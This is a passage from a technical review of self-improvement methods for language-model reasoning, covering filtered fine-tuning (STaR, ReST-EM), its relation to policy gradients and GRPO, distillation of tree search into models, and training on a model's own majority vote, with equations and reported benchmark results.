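| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The GSM8K result is much weaker in absolute terms. By the end, the model without hints had solved only 25% of the training questions, and hints added another 0.5% of the questions, so they could hardly have made much difference.

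The filter also keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues tried another way to solve more questions, sampling at higher temperatures to make the output more varied. The final models were worse because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The loop also needs a starting model that sometimes reaches correct answers through sound reasoning. It could not get started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

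### Filtering as a policy gradient

Write x for a question, y for a complete solution including its reasoning, and r(x,y) for a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The policy's pass@1 on x is the total probability of its correct solutions:

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

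$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

One can estimate the right-hand side by sampling N solutions, summing the log-probability gradients of the correct ones, and dividing by N. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions follows the same sum of gradients. One small fine-tuning step on fresh, filtered samples is therefore a policy-gradient step with a 0/1 reward, a connection Zelikman and colleagues also draw.

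Filtering also defines an exact target, the policy conditioned on being correct:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

This distribution gives wrong solutions no probability and leaves the relative odds of the correct ones unchanged. Averaging the same gradient over q instead of over the whole policy gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x).$$

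*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this identity and builds a training method on it. Dividing by the number of samples gives the gradient of pass@1, while dividing by each question's number of correct samples gives the gradient of log pass@1.

The weighting of questions matters most for hard ones. With 32 samples each, a question the policy solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, and one it solves 10% of the time yields about 3. If every correct solution has equal weight in training, the easy question gets about nine times as much total weight as the hard one. Normalising per question gives both the same total weight. If training could adjust the log-odds of success on each question separately, the gradient for a question solved 1% of the time would be about 0.01 under the pass@1 objective and 0.99 under its logarithm.

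The equivalence with policy gradients holds only for one small step on fresh samples. STaR takes many steps on each batch, so most steps use samples from an earlier version of the policy. It also decodes greedily, so it generates only one of the policy's many possible solutions to each question. STaR lowers the probability of a wrong solution only by raising the probability of correct ones, whereas GRPO lowers it directly. Every round of STaR restarts from the original model, so a round's progress carries over only through the solutions it contributes to the next training set.

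### Solved and unsolved training questions

These methods should be judged by whether accuracy improves on questions outside the training set. Accuracy on the training questions is a poor measure, because even a lookup table with a separate distribution over solutions for each question could score well. Training such a policy fully on the filtered samples would put all its probability on correct solutions, so it would score 100% on every training question it had solved at least once. With 32 samples per question, it has a 97% chance of solving a question at least once if its pass@1 is 10%, and a 27% chance if its pass@1 is 1%. On new questions, it would be no better than before.

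Questions that the policy never solves contribute nothing to the training set. The filtered distribution q is undefined for them, because p is zero or the sample contains no correct solution. Because a network shares its weights across questions, training on the solved ones can help it solve others, whereas a lookup table could only keep sampling until it happened to draw a correct solution. Without hints, STaR learned addition in stages, doing badly on n-digit sums until it was good at (n − 1)-digit sums.

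Hints instead change how the model samples. With the answer in the prompt, the model may find reasoning that it would almost never write otherwise. In arithmetic, this let the model learn problems of several lengths at once. But the model may also work backwards from the answer and write an invalid justification. When researchers at Google DeepMind tried hints in preliminary experiments for the next method, they got many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, and they left hints out.

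### ReST-EM

That method is ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Beyond Human Data*. It samples many solutions per question instead of one, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the base model on them and repeats. The letters EM stand for expectation-maximisation, an old statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the method starts from a lower bound on the log of pass@1. For any distribution q that contains only correct solutions,

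$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The E-step holds the policy fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the bound. This q is the policy conditioned on being correct, and it makes the bound equal to log p. The M-step holds q fixed and trains the policy towards it. If both steps are exact, log p can't fall from one round to the next.

The guarantee covers only the training questions and assumes perfect optimisation. The loss that Singh and colleagues use leaves out the division by p(x), so by itself it weights questions as pass@1 does. They offset this by keeping at most 10 correct solutions per question. In the example above, the easy question would contribute 10 solutions and the hard one still 3, a weighting between those of the two objectives.

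They trained models from Google's PaLM 2 family on 7,500 problems from MATH, with 32 samples per problem, and on 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming tasks, with 64 samples per problem. They report that on MATH, the small model, PaLM 2-S, improved by 5.9 percentage points and the large one, PaLM 2-L, by 6.3. On APPS, a coding version of PaLM 2-S improved by 5.6 points and PaLM 2-L by 6.4.

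Most of the gain came early. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training questions kept rising linearly on both datasets, as expected from the lookup table, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small number of problems. A single round with three times as many solutions per question scored 40.3% on MATH, so repeating the loop seems to help slightly more than collecting extra data from the base model. The differences are small, though, and Singh and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs.

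Restarting from the base model each round gave about the same accuracy on APPS as continuing from the previous round's model, but transferred much better to HumanEval.

After training, PaLM 2-L's single greedy answers were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% for a majority vote over 64 samples from the base model. A majority vote over 64 samples from the trained model was right 48.8% of the time. Pass@k improved at every k that Singh and colleagues tried, usually most at k = 1. Training therefore moved part of the advantage of search into the policy, but it also improved the results of search, which contradicts the strict form of the transfer claim.

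### Different selectors for the same loop

The answer key is not the only possible filter, even when one is available. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran expert iteration on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind and compared three selectors, each with 96 candidates:

- The answer key, as in STaR but without hints.
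- An outcome reward model, a network that learns to predict from the written steps whether a solution will end correctly. The loop keeps the solution with the highest score.
- A process reward model, which learns from human judgements of individual steps. The model proposes 96 candidates for the next step, the loop keeps the best, and the model continues from there.

Training on solutions selected with the answer key raised the greedy accuracy of a model prompted with five worked examples from 45.7% to 63.6%, and training on solutions selected with the outcome reward model raised it to 68.5%. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model's scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final outcome only 77% of the time. The reward model was apparently a better selector than the answer key because it had learned to check the reasoning, and so gave higher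 scores to solutions that reached the right answer through correct steps.

Human raters found the same difference when they looked for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers. When the outcome model ranked the samples at test time, the raters found mistakes in 12.4% of these solutions after training with the answer key and 5.5% after training with the outcome model. One solution used the statement "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the correct total of 12 face masks. The raters often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

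A second set of runs gives some of the cleanest evidence for amortization in this literature. Uesato and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions, then applied expert iteration with the outcome model. Expert iteration raised greedy accuracy by 9.9 points, from 58.9% to 68.8%. When a reward model picked the answer from 96 samples at test time, it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 85.9% to 87.3%. Most of the greedy improvement was therefore already achievable through search before expert iteration, and greedy accuracy after training was still far below accuracy with search.

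### Expert iteration and PPO

If filtered fine-tuning is close to a policy gradient, a full policy-gradient method should not do much better under similar conditions. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* by comparing expert iteration with PPO on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round of expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per question, removed wrong ones and duplicates, and restarted training from the pretrained model.

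Starting from models fine-tuned on human solutions to GSM8K, expert iteration reached 48% and 53% for the two model sizes, and PPO with the same 0/1 reward reached 44% and 51%. Expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds. Without human solutions, PPO reached 32% and 41% on GSM8K, and expert iteration reached 31% and 40%. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, expert iteration reached 58% and 69%, and PPO reached 44% and 51%.

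Starting from the fine-tuned models, PPO peaked after about 60,000 solutions, while expert iteration used around ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO needs more memory and so generates solutions more slowly. In the runs without human solutions, cutting expert iteration to 4 samples per question made the sample counts similar but lowered accuracy by a few points.

Havrilla and colleagues think the methods perform alike because neither explores much beyond what the starting model already does. They cite the 7B model's pass@96, which was 76% after two passes through the human solutions, 72% after four, and 80% after expert iteration. Half of expert iteration's eight-point gain over the four-pass model therefore only restores variety that the extra fine-tuning had removed. The other four points fit less well with their conclusion that training finds no solutions beyond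 the reach of light fine-tuning.

### One try after training and the starting model's vote

The experiments by Uesato and Havrilla and their colleagues include everything needed for a first test of the majority-vote ceiling. All figures below are accuracies on test questions, with votes over 96 samples for the 70B and fine-tuned Llama models:

| Starting model and task | Start, greedy | Start, majority vote | After expert iteration, greedy |
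|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, prompted, GSM8K (Uesato and colleagues) | 45.7% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| 70B, fine-tuned, GSM8K (Uesato and colleagues) | 58.9% | 77.7% | 65.0% |
| 7B, prompted, GSM8K (Havrilla and colleagues) | 5% | 14% | 31% |
| 7B, fine-tuned, GSM8K (Havrilla and colleagues) | 41% | 47% | 48% |
| 13B, fine-tuned, GSM8K (Havrilla and colleagues) | 48% | 53% | 53% |
| 7B, prompted, SVAMP (Havrilla and colleagues) | 6% | 20% | 58% |

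The selector in every row is the answer key. Models that started with only a prompt ended well above their own majority vote. Those that had already learned from human solutions ended near it or, in the 70B case, almost 13 points below it. So training with a verifier can take a model past its own majority vote, but doesn't guarantee it. On the training questions, the answer key provides enough information to beat the vote. The shortfall appears on new questions, where the network has to generalise from the solutions it was trained on.

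The prompted models probably gained so much partly because they had more basic things to learn, such as how to lay out a solution and state an answer. The measured gain also depends a lot on the decoding method used to produce the single answer. The prompted 70B model got 45.7% with greedy decoding but only 22.3% with a single sample at temperature 1.

### What wrong solutions add

GRPO learns from wrong solutions as well as correct ones by subtracting a baseline from every reward, which gives wrong solutions negative weight. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero. With unlimited fresh samples and tiny steps, wrong solutions would therefore add nothing, which is a reason to doubt the common assumption that learning from them explained GRPO's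 success.

Real training uses a few samples and larger steps. If all eight samples for a question are correct, filtered fine-tuning still raises the probability of those eight solutions and lowers that of correct solutions that weren't sampled. Over many updates, this narrows the range of solutions without improving accuracy. GRPO gives all eight samples an advantage of zero, so they don't change the policy.

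Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They compared GRPO with RAFT, which filters fresh samples from the current policy at every iteration, and with RAFT++, which adds GRPO's correction for slightly stale samples and its clipping. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per question:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
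|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models without training on any wrong solutions. It learned faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, but then its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, had dropped much faster under RAFT++, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of exploration. When they raised the upper clipping limit for the Llama model, entropy fell less and RAFT++ did better late in training. Training on wrong solutions is thus one way to preserve variety, but there may be others.

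Wrong samples can also do harm. When every sample for a question is wrong, plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 lowers the probability of all of them without any information about what should replace them. In the ablations, removing such questions brought the largest improvement over plain REINFORCE. GRPO removes them automatically and also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but the division added little.

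*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap between filtering and GRPO. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on at most 100 synthetic counting problems, and its main hypotheses were registered in advance. The filtered runs sampled 192 solutions per problem from the base model once, then trained on the correct ones for several passes. On 300 new problems, the base model scored 67.3%, the filtered runs between 65.9% and 69.6%, and the GRPO runs between 74.3% and 78.8%. The study searched 27 training configurations for the filtered runs but used a single recipe for GRPO.

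Fresh samples and problem difficulty may also explain part of this gap, along with wrong solutions. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. Three rounds of filtering, with new samples each time, recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap on one set of problems, though rerunning the same evaluation on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry also kept every correct solution, so the filtered data consisted mostly of easy problems. On the mixed set, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training solutions. Since GRPO's advantage was concentrated on hard problems, limiting the number of solutions kept per problem, as ReST-EM does, might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

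The same experiment shows that much of a gain in pass@1 can come from presentation. With sampling at temperature 1, accuracy rose from 42.5% for the base model to 51–54% after filtering and 70–77% after GRPO. A control run that rewarded the model just for finishing with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. On a subset of 100 problems, with 64 tries at each, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models 95.7–96.7%, a difference too small to detect with so few problems. Here GRPO made the model far more reliable without noticeably changing which problems it could solve.

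## Distilling tree search into language models

STaR and its successors filter solutions only after the model has finished writing them. Tree search also evaluates partial solutions, so it could drop a bad step before the model builds on it. It could also distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the same answer by luck, because it tracks where each step tends to lead.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han et al., 2022) combined search and training for formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian et al., 2024) and *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2025) later applied this approach to ordinary written mathematics.

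### From moves to reasoning steps

| | AlphaZero | Guan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Polu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | board position | solution so far | solution so far | statements still to prove |
| One branch | a move | a line of reasoning with Python code | a sentence | a proof command |
| Branches from a node | every legal move | 8 sampled steps | sampled steps | 8 sampled commands |
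| Value estimate | predicted game result | results of rollouts, later also a learned step score | learned score for a partial solution | predicted length of the remaining proof |
| What the policy copies | visit shares | the two best correct solutions | correct solutions | commands from successful proofs |

A chess position has around 30 legal moves, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token reasoning step has 10¹⁵⁰ possible wordings, nearly all of them nonsense. No program can list them all, so the policy proposes a few and the search chooses among those. If the policy gives the key step a probability of 1%, eight samples include it only about 8% of the time. The Hex search could not miss a move this way because it tried every legal one.

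Sampling also changes the policy's training target. Visit counts work well for a fixed list of moves, but eight sampled sentences will rarely recur word for word, so all three groups train the policy on the text of successful paths instead. This is closer to imitating the chosen move, which was the weaker of the two targets in Hex. Information from the search about rejected steps goes mostly into the value estimate.

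The search also relies on that estimate for more than it does in board games. The rules of Go determine the winner in both training and play, but an answer key covers only the training questions. On a new question, the search has to use a learned score both to choose between steps and to pick the final answer.

### rStar-Math

Guan and colleagues collected 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers and searched for solutions to each. One rollout works like this:

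1. The policy writes eight candidates for the next step, each a comment in plain language followed by Python code.
2. The program runs each candidate's code together with the code of all earlier steps, and discards candidates that crash.
3. It follows the candidate with the highest score, using essentially the selection formula from Hex with c = 2, and repeats the process until it reaches a final answer.
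4. It compares this answer with the key and adds +1 or −1 to the total of every step on the path.

The first filter checks only that the code runs, so it misses code that runs but is wrong. After 16 rollouts, each step has a value Q, the average result of the rollouts that passed through it. The policy then trains on the two correct solutions per problem with the highest average Q.

Guan and colleagues consider Q too noisy to serve as an exact score for a step. After 16 rollouts, a difference between 0.5 and 0.6 may mean nothing, but the best and worst candidates are usually easy to tell apart. They therefore train a second network, the process preference model, on pairs of good and bad steps that follow the same beginning. Its loss for a pair is

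$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}}\big),$$

where r is the network's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the good step leads by 2. From the third round on, these scores also supply starting values for the search.

Each round fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, starting from its original weights. The table gives accuracy on MATH and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students. "Alone" means one greedy answer. With search, the preference model picks one of 8 solutions on MATH and one of 16 on AIME.

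| Round | MATH, alone | MATH, with search | AIME, alone | AIME, with search | Training problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.8% | – | 0.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 60.2% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 90.3% |

The policy without search improved in every round, but from the second round on, search scored 11 to 13 points higher on MATH. After four rounds, a single answer from the policy was better than search had been in the first round, but well short of search in the second. AlphaGo Zero showed the same pattern.

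Most of the improvement in the search came from the preference model. When Guan and colleagues kept the first round's policy but used the fourth round's preference model, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Using the fourth round's policy as well added only 2.4 points. Much of what the system learned is therefore in the preference model, which isn't used when the policy generates a single answer without search.

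The search produced better training data than plain sampling. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on three sets of correct solutions, with up to two per problem. The model scored 72.4% on MATH with randomly sampled solutions, 73.4% with solutions that an outcome reward model ranked highest, and 78.4% with solutions from the tree search. They attribute the gain to the quality of the individual steps. But the search probably also solved harder problems that sampling missed, so its training set may have included a wider range of problems, and the comparison can't separate that effect from step quality.

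There are reasons to be careful about treating this system as a case of self-improvement. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model, generated the first round's solutions, so the loop began with distillation from a much larger model, although Guan and colleagues present their method as not needing such distillation. After the later rounds, the small policy beat this teacher on MATH (78.4% to 75.3%) but remained 10 points behind it on AMC 2023, another competition set. Much of the jump in solved training problems in round 4 came from extra search, because Guan and colleagues gave unsolved problems 64 and then 128 more rollouts. When they checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved, 19 had a wrong answer in the key.

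Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model scores 82.6% on MATH with one answer per problem, higher than the final rStar-Math policy. On AIME, the harder benchmark, it does far worse than that policy (6.0% against 26.7%). Tree search was therefore not the only way to get strong single answers from this base model.

### Step values in ReST-MCTS

Zhang and colleagues do ask their value model for an exact score. The value of a partial solution starts at 0 and changes with each step k:

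$$v_k=\max\!\left(v_{k-1}+\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k),\;0\right).$$

Here m_k is the smallest number of further steps that leads to a correct answer in the tree. The term r_k is 0 if some continuation of the step reaches a correct answer and 1 if none does. In a three-step solution with no mistakes, the value rises from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is bad, m_k stays at 2 and the value drops from 1/3 to 1/9. The value reflects both progress and correctness, and no person has to label the steps.

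Both the policy and the value model train on what the search finds. Unlike in rStar-Math, each round continues from the previous round's policy. The table shows accuracy on MATH without search, with two rounds of the plain filtering method ReST-EM for comparison:

| Model | Before | Search, round 1 | Search, round 2 | ReST-EM, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
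| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 25.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe continuous self-improvement, which holds for the average over their three benchmarks, but on MATH the second round made two of the three models worse. Llama improved a lot, but it already reached 30.0% before training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so most of its first-round gain may be from learning to answer without them. After two rounds, their method's advantage over ReST-EM is less than a point for Llama and Mistral, and SciGLM did better with plain filtering.

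Search at test time gave better results. On MATH, search with the retrained value model reached 48.5%, while a majority vote using the same number of tokens reached 42.5%. After only one round of training, search did not beat the vote at every budget. Apparently, the value model has to be quite good before search with it beats a majority vote.

### Formal proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Each tactic either finishes the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply. If Lean accepts the whole sequence, the statement is proved. This avoids a problem in STaR and rStar-Math, where a solution could reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

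Polu and colleagues at OpenAI point out two ways in which proving still differs from a board game. First, a tactic may contain any mathematical expression, such as a number that satisfies an equation, so there are infinitely many possible moves. Second, proving has no opponent, whereas self-play always matches a program against one of its own strength, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty. A prover given a statement far beyond its ability fails and gets nothing to learn from. They therefore give the prover many statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, and let the loop progress from easier statements to harder ones.

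The policy is a language model with 774 million parameters. It is used with best-first search, which is simpler than MCTS. The program takes the open goal with the highest value, samples eight tactics for it, runs them in Lean and adds the resulting goals to its list. It repeats these steps up to 512 times. The same language model provides the values by predicting the length of the remaining proof, with a separate category for goals it predicts will remain unproved. Goals with shorter predicted proofs get higher values.

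Every round runs one search on each of about 25,000 statements from Lean's mathematical library. The tactics in successful proofs become training data for the policy. Goals that those searches visited but never proved become negative examples for the value estimate, even though some may be provable. The success rate on unseen library statements rose from 56.3% to 62.6% over eight rounds. Progress on competition problems was slow at first and picked up later.

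Polu and colleagues call these rates pass@1, but one attempt is a complete search that may try as many as 4,096 tactics. The rates therefore measure the policy together with its search, and we can't tell from them how much a single sampled proof improved. Retraining was still a better use of computation than search alone. Expert iteration proved far more statements than a control run that kept searching with the same model, even after an adjustment that gave the control the same total computation.

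Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, published in *Nature* in 2025, is closer to AlphaZero and much larger. It trained on about 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean, and it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants of each and continued training on them, sometimes for days. Training was then part of the search for one answer, rather than a way to reduce later search.

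### DeepSeek's failed attempt

In its 2025 report on R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, DeepSeek lists MCTS among the methods that did not work. Its researchers had the model divide answers into smaller parts, searched over these parts using a value model, and trained both models on the results.

DeepSeek gave two main reasons for the failure. Text has a far larger search space than chess, and when they limited how far the search could extend each node, it got stuck in local optima. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guides every step, its errors affect everything the search produces. They concluded that search with an existing value model can help at test time, but repeatedly improving a model through its own search remains difficult.

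This fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues well. After starting from a larger model's solutions, rStar-Math's policy gained only 2 to 4 points per round on MATH, so it is a weaker counterexample than it seems. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO on whole answers instead of using tree search.

### Search records from board games

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) search over moves in board games instead of text. They train a separate MuZero-style program on each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. The program runs 50 simulations at each recorded position. A script then turns the result into a short written comparison containing the chosen move, at most one alternative, and an opponent's reply where available. The script replays every line under the rules of the game, so the written consequences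 match what happens in play. Unlike in rStar-Math, the language model takes no part in the search, so its weaknesses can't limit the quality of the records.

In the most successful training method, the language model sees only the position and writes its own answer. A frozen teacher also sees the search record, and the language model learns to match the teacher's predictions at each token. Molfetta and colleagues compared this method with direct fine-tuning on the search records and with a control that uses the same teacher method but takes its moves and explanations from a simple rule-based player that does no search.

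| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on search records | Teacher with rule-based player | Teacher with search records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1% | 30.3% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9% | 75.4% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

These figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the training data contained no mathematics. The headline result is a 12.5-point gain for Qwen3-4B-Base, but the control without search gained 9.8 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something other than search, perhaps practice in working through a problem and stating an answer in the required form. Chaudhry's control run, which rewarded the model just for finishing with a clear answer, also suggests this. For the other three models, the search records added little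 or nothing in mathematics beyond what the control gave.

In games outside the training set, the search records helped more. They raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base from 15% to 45%, compared with 35% for the control. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B rose from 53.7% to 62.7%, compared with 55.8% for the control. Llama won 50% of its games with either the search records or the control. Many of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that Molfetta and colleagues played few games per condition. With thinking on, direct fine-tuning cut the share of Qwen3-8B's moves that were legal from 100% to 30.6%.

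### Distilling the result or the procedure

People use "internalising search" to mean two different things. One is distilling the result of the search, as in rStar-Math, where the policy learns to write the path that the search selected, without the dead ends. The other is distilling the procedure, so that the policy itself tries an approach, checks it, abandons it and tries another, all within one long answer.

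*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared training on the results of search with training on the search procedure, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 40 from 2, 3, 5 and 10, one solution is 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 10 = 80, 80 ÷ 2 = 40. A model that learns from results is trained on only those three equations. The training text for a model that learns the procedure might begin with 10 × 5 = 50, 3 × 2 = 6 and 50 − 6 = 44, followed by a note that 44 misses the target, a return to the start, and the correct solution.

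Gandhi and colleagues trained two networks of 250 million parameters from scratch on the same 500,000 puzzles. One learned from optimal solutions, and the other from the written-out searches of 12 simple programs, which solved only 57% of the puzzles. The network trained on optimal solutions solved 25.7% of new puzzles, while the one trained on searches solved 51.3%, despite having seen far fewer correct solutions.

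The second network was slightly less accurate than the average of the programs it had learned from, but it had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two arithmetic errors per answer. It didn't just copy one program, since its closest match, a depth-first search, had an overlap score of only 0.57 in the positions visited. Gandhi and colleagues then improved the network with STaR and with a policy-gradient method. The resulting models solved 36% of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve.

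The 25.7% and 51.3% scores each come from one sample per network, but the samples differ greatly in length. The first network writes three equations. The second can use up to 4,096 tokens, and its answer counts as correct if a valid solution appears anywhere in it. A program can check Countdown solutions exactly, so a fairer test would let the first network keep sampling until it had used as many tokens as the second.

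The same problem affects pass@1 for any model that searches within its answer. Suppose one short attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and a long answer contains up to eight independent attempts. If the model always recognises a correct attempt and never accepts a wrong one, the long answer succeeds 83% of the time. This is the pass@8 of the short attempts, but it counts as pass@1. If the model accepts one in ten wrong attempts, the figure falls to 66%, and unlimited attempts would not raise it above 71%. The model selects among its own attempts within the long answer, so the answer's accuracy depends on how well the model checks its work.

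Reinforcement learning can produce such answers without training on written-out searches. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, directly from a base model with rewards for correct answers and the right format. In the first version of its report, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The longer answers included rechecking and changes of approach. Some of the gain must come from better individual steps and some from taking more of them, but pass@1 alone can't separate the two. If answers become ten times as long, a majority vote over ten short samples from the base model would be a fairer baseline than a single sample.

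Distilling the procedure therefore saves less computation than distilling the result. Search trajectories for Countdown with five numbers can reach 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), which also uses Countdown, notes that a transformer's time and memory requirements grow with the square of the length, and suggests training models to search implicitly instead. Even so, generating one long answer can take much less computation than an external search. On AIME, Guan and colleagues generate about 15,700 tokens for each of 16 solutions, or roughly 250,000 tokens per problem.

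The two kinds of distillation can also mix. Guan and colleagues give an example of their system abandoning its first three steps and starting again with a simpler method, although nothing in the training data or prompt was meant to teach this. Conversely, the policy-gradient reward that Gandhi and colleagues used depends on the search's length as well as its success, which favors skipping branches that the model has learned to predict.

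## Training a model on its own majority vote

A majority vote needs no labels, so a model can train on any question whose answers a script can compare. But the vote adds no outside information, unlike an answer key or the rules of a game. When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, they suggested using the vote to generate training data, then fine-tuning the model so that a single run becomes more accurate. If such training only distils the vote, single-run accuracy should end at or below the starting model's majority-vote accuracy.

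### Fine-tuning once on the winning answers

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried this with PaLM-540B. For each question in a benchmark's training set, they sampled 32 chains of reasoning and kept every chain that reached the most common answer. They fine-tuned the model once on these chains and tested it on separate questions.

Keeping every chain that reaches the winning answer gives more weight to answers with more votes. A question contributes 30 training examples if 30 of its 32 chains agree, but only 8 if the winning answer got 8 votes. On GSM8K, answers with a larger share of the votes were more likely to be correct, so incorrect winning answers made up relatively little of the training data.

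The table compares a single greedy answer with a majority vote, before and after training. DROP tests reading comprehension involving numbers, ARC and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice sets, and the two ANLI sets test the ability to judge whether one text follows from another.

| Benchmark | One try, before | Vote, before | One try, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% |
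| DROP | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC (Challenge) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

After training, a single answer from the model scored 0.4 to 2.0 points below the majority vote from before training on the first three benchmarks, and 0.8 to 3.9 points above it on the other three. The benchmark questions were new to the model, so it could score above or below the vote. On the training questions, perfect imitation could only have matched the vote.

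On the three benchmarks where a single answer from the trained model beat the original model's majority vote, the model may have learned something about the task as well as better reasoning. Training raised its accuracy on ANLI-A3 from 55.8% to 66.9% when it answered directly, without writing any reasoning, which is also above the original model's majority vote. The reasoning mattered more on GSM8K, where training only on the winning answers brought the model to 61.6%, compared with 73.5% when the data included the reasoning chains.

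The majority vote also improved on all six benchmarks. On GSM8K, a vote over five samples from the trained model was more accurate than a vote over 32 samples from the original model.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues took all their votes before training began, so the improved model never got to vote on its own training data. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, repeat the vote throughout training. One step on one question goes like this:

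1. The current policy writes 64 answers.
2. A script takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. The script keeps 32 of the 64 answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the policy on these 32 answers, and the next vote uses the updated policy.

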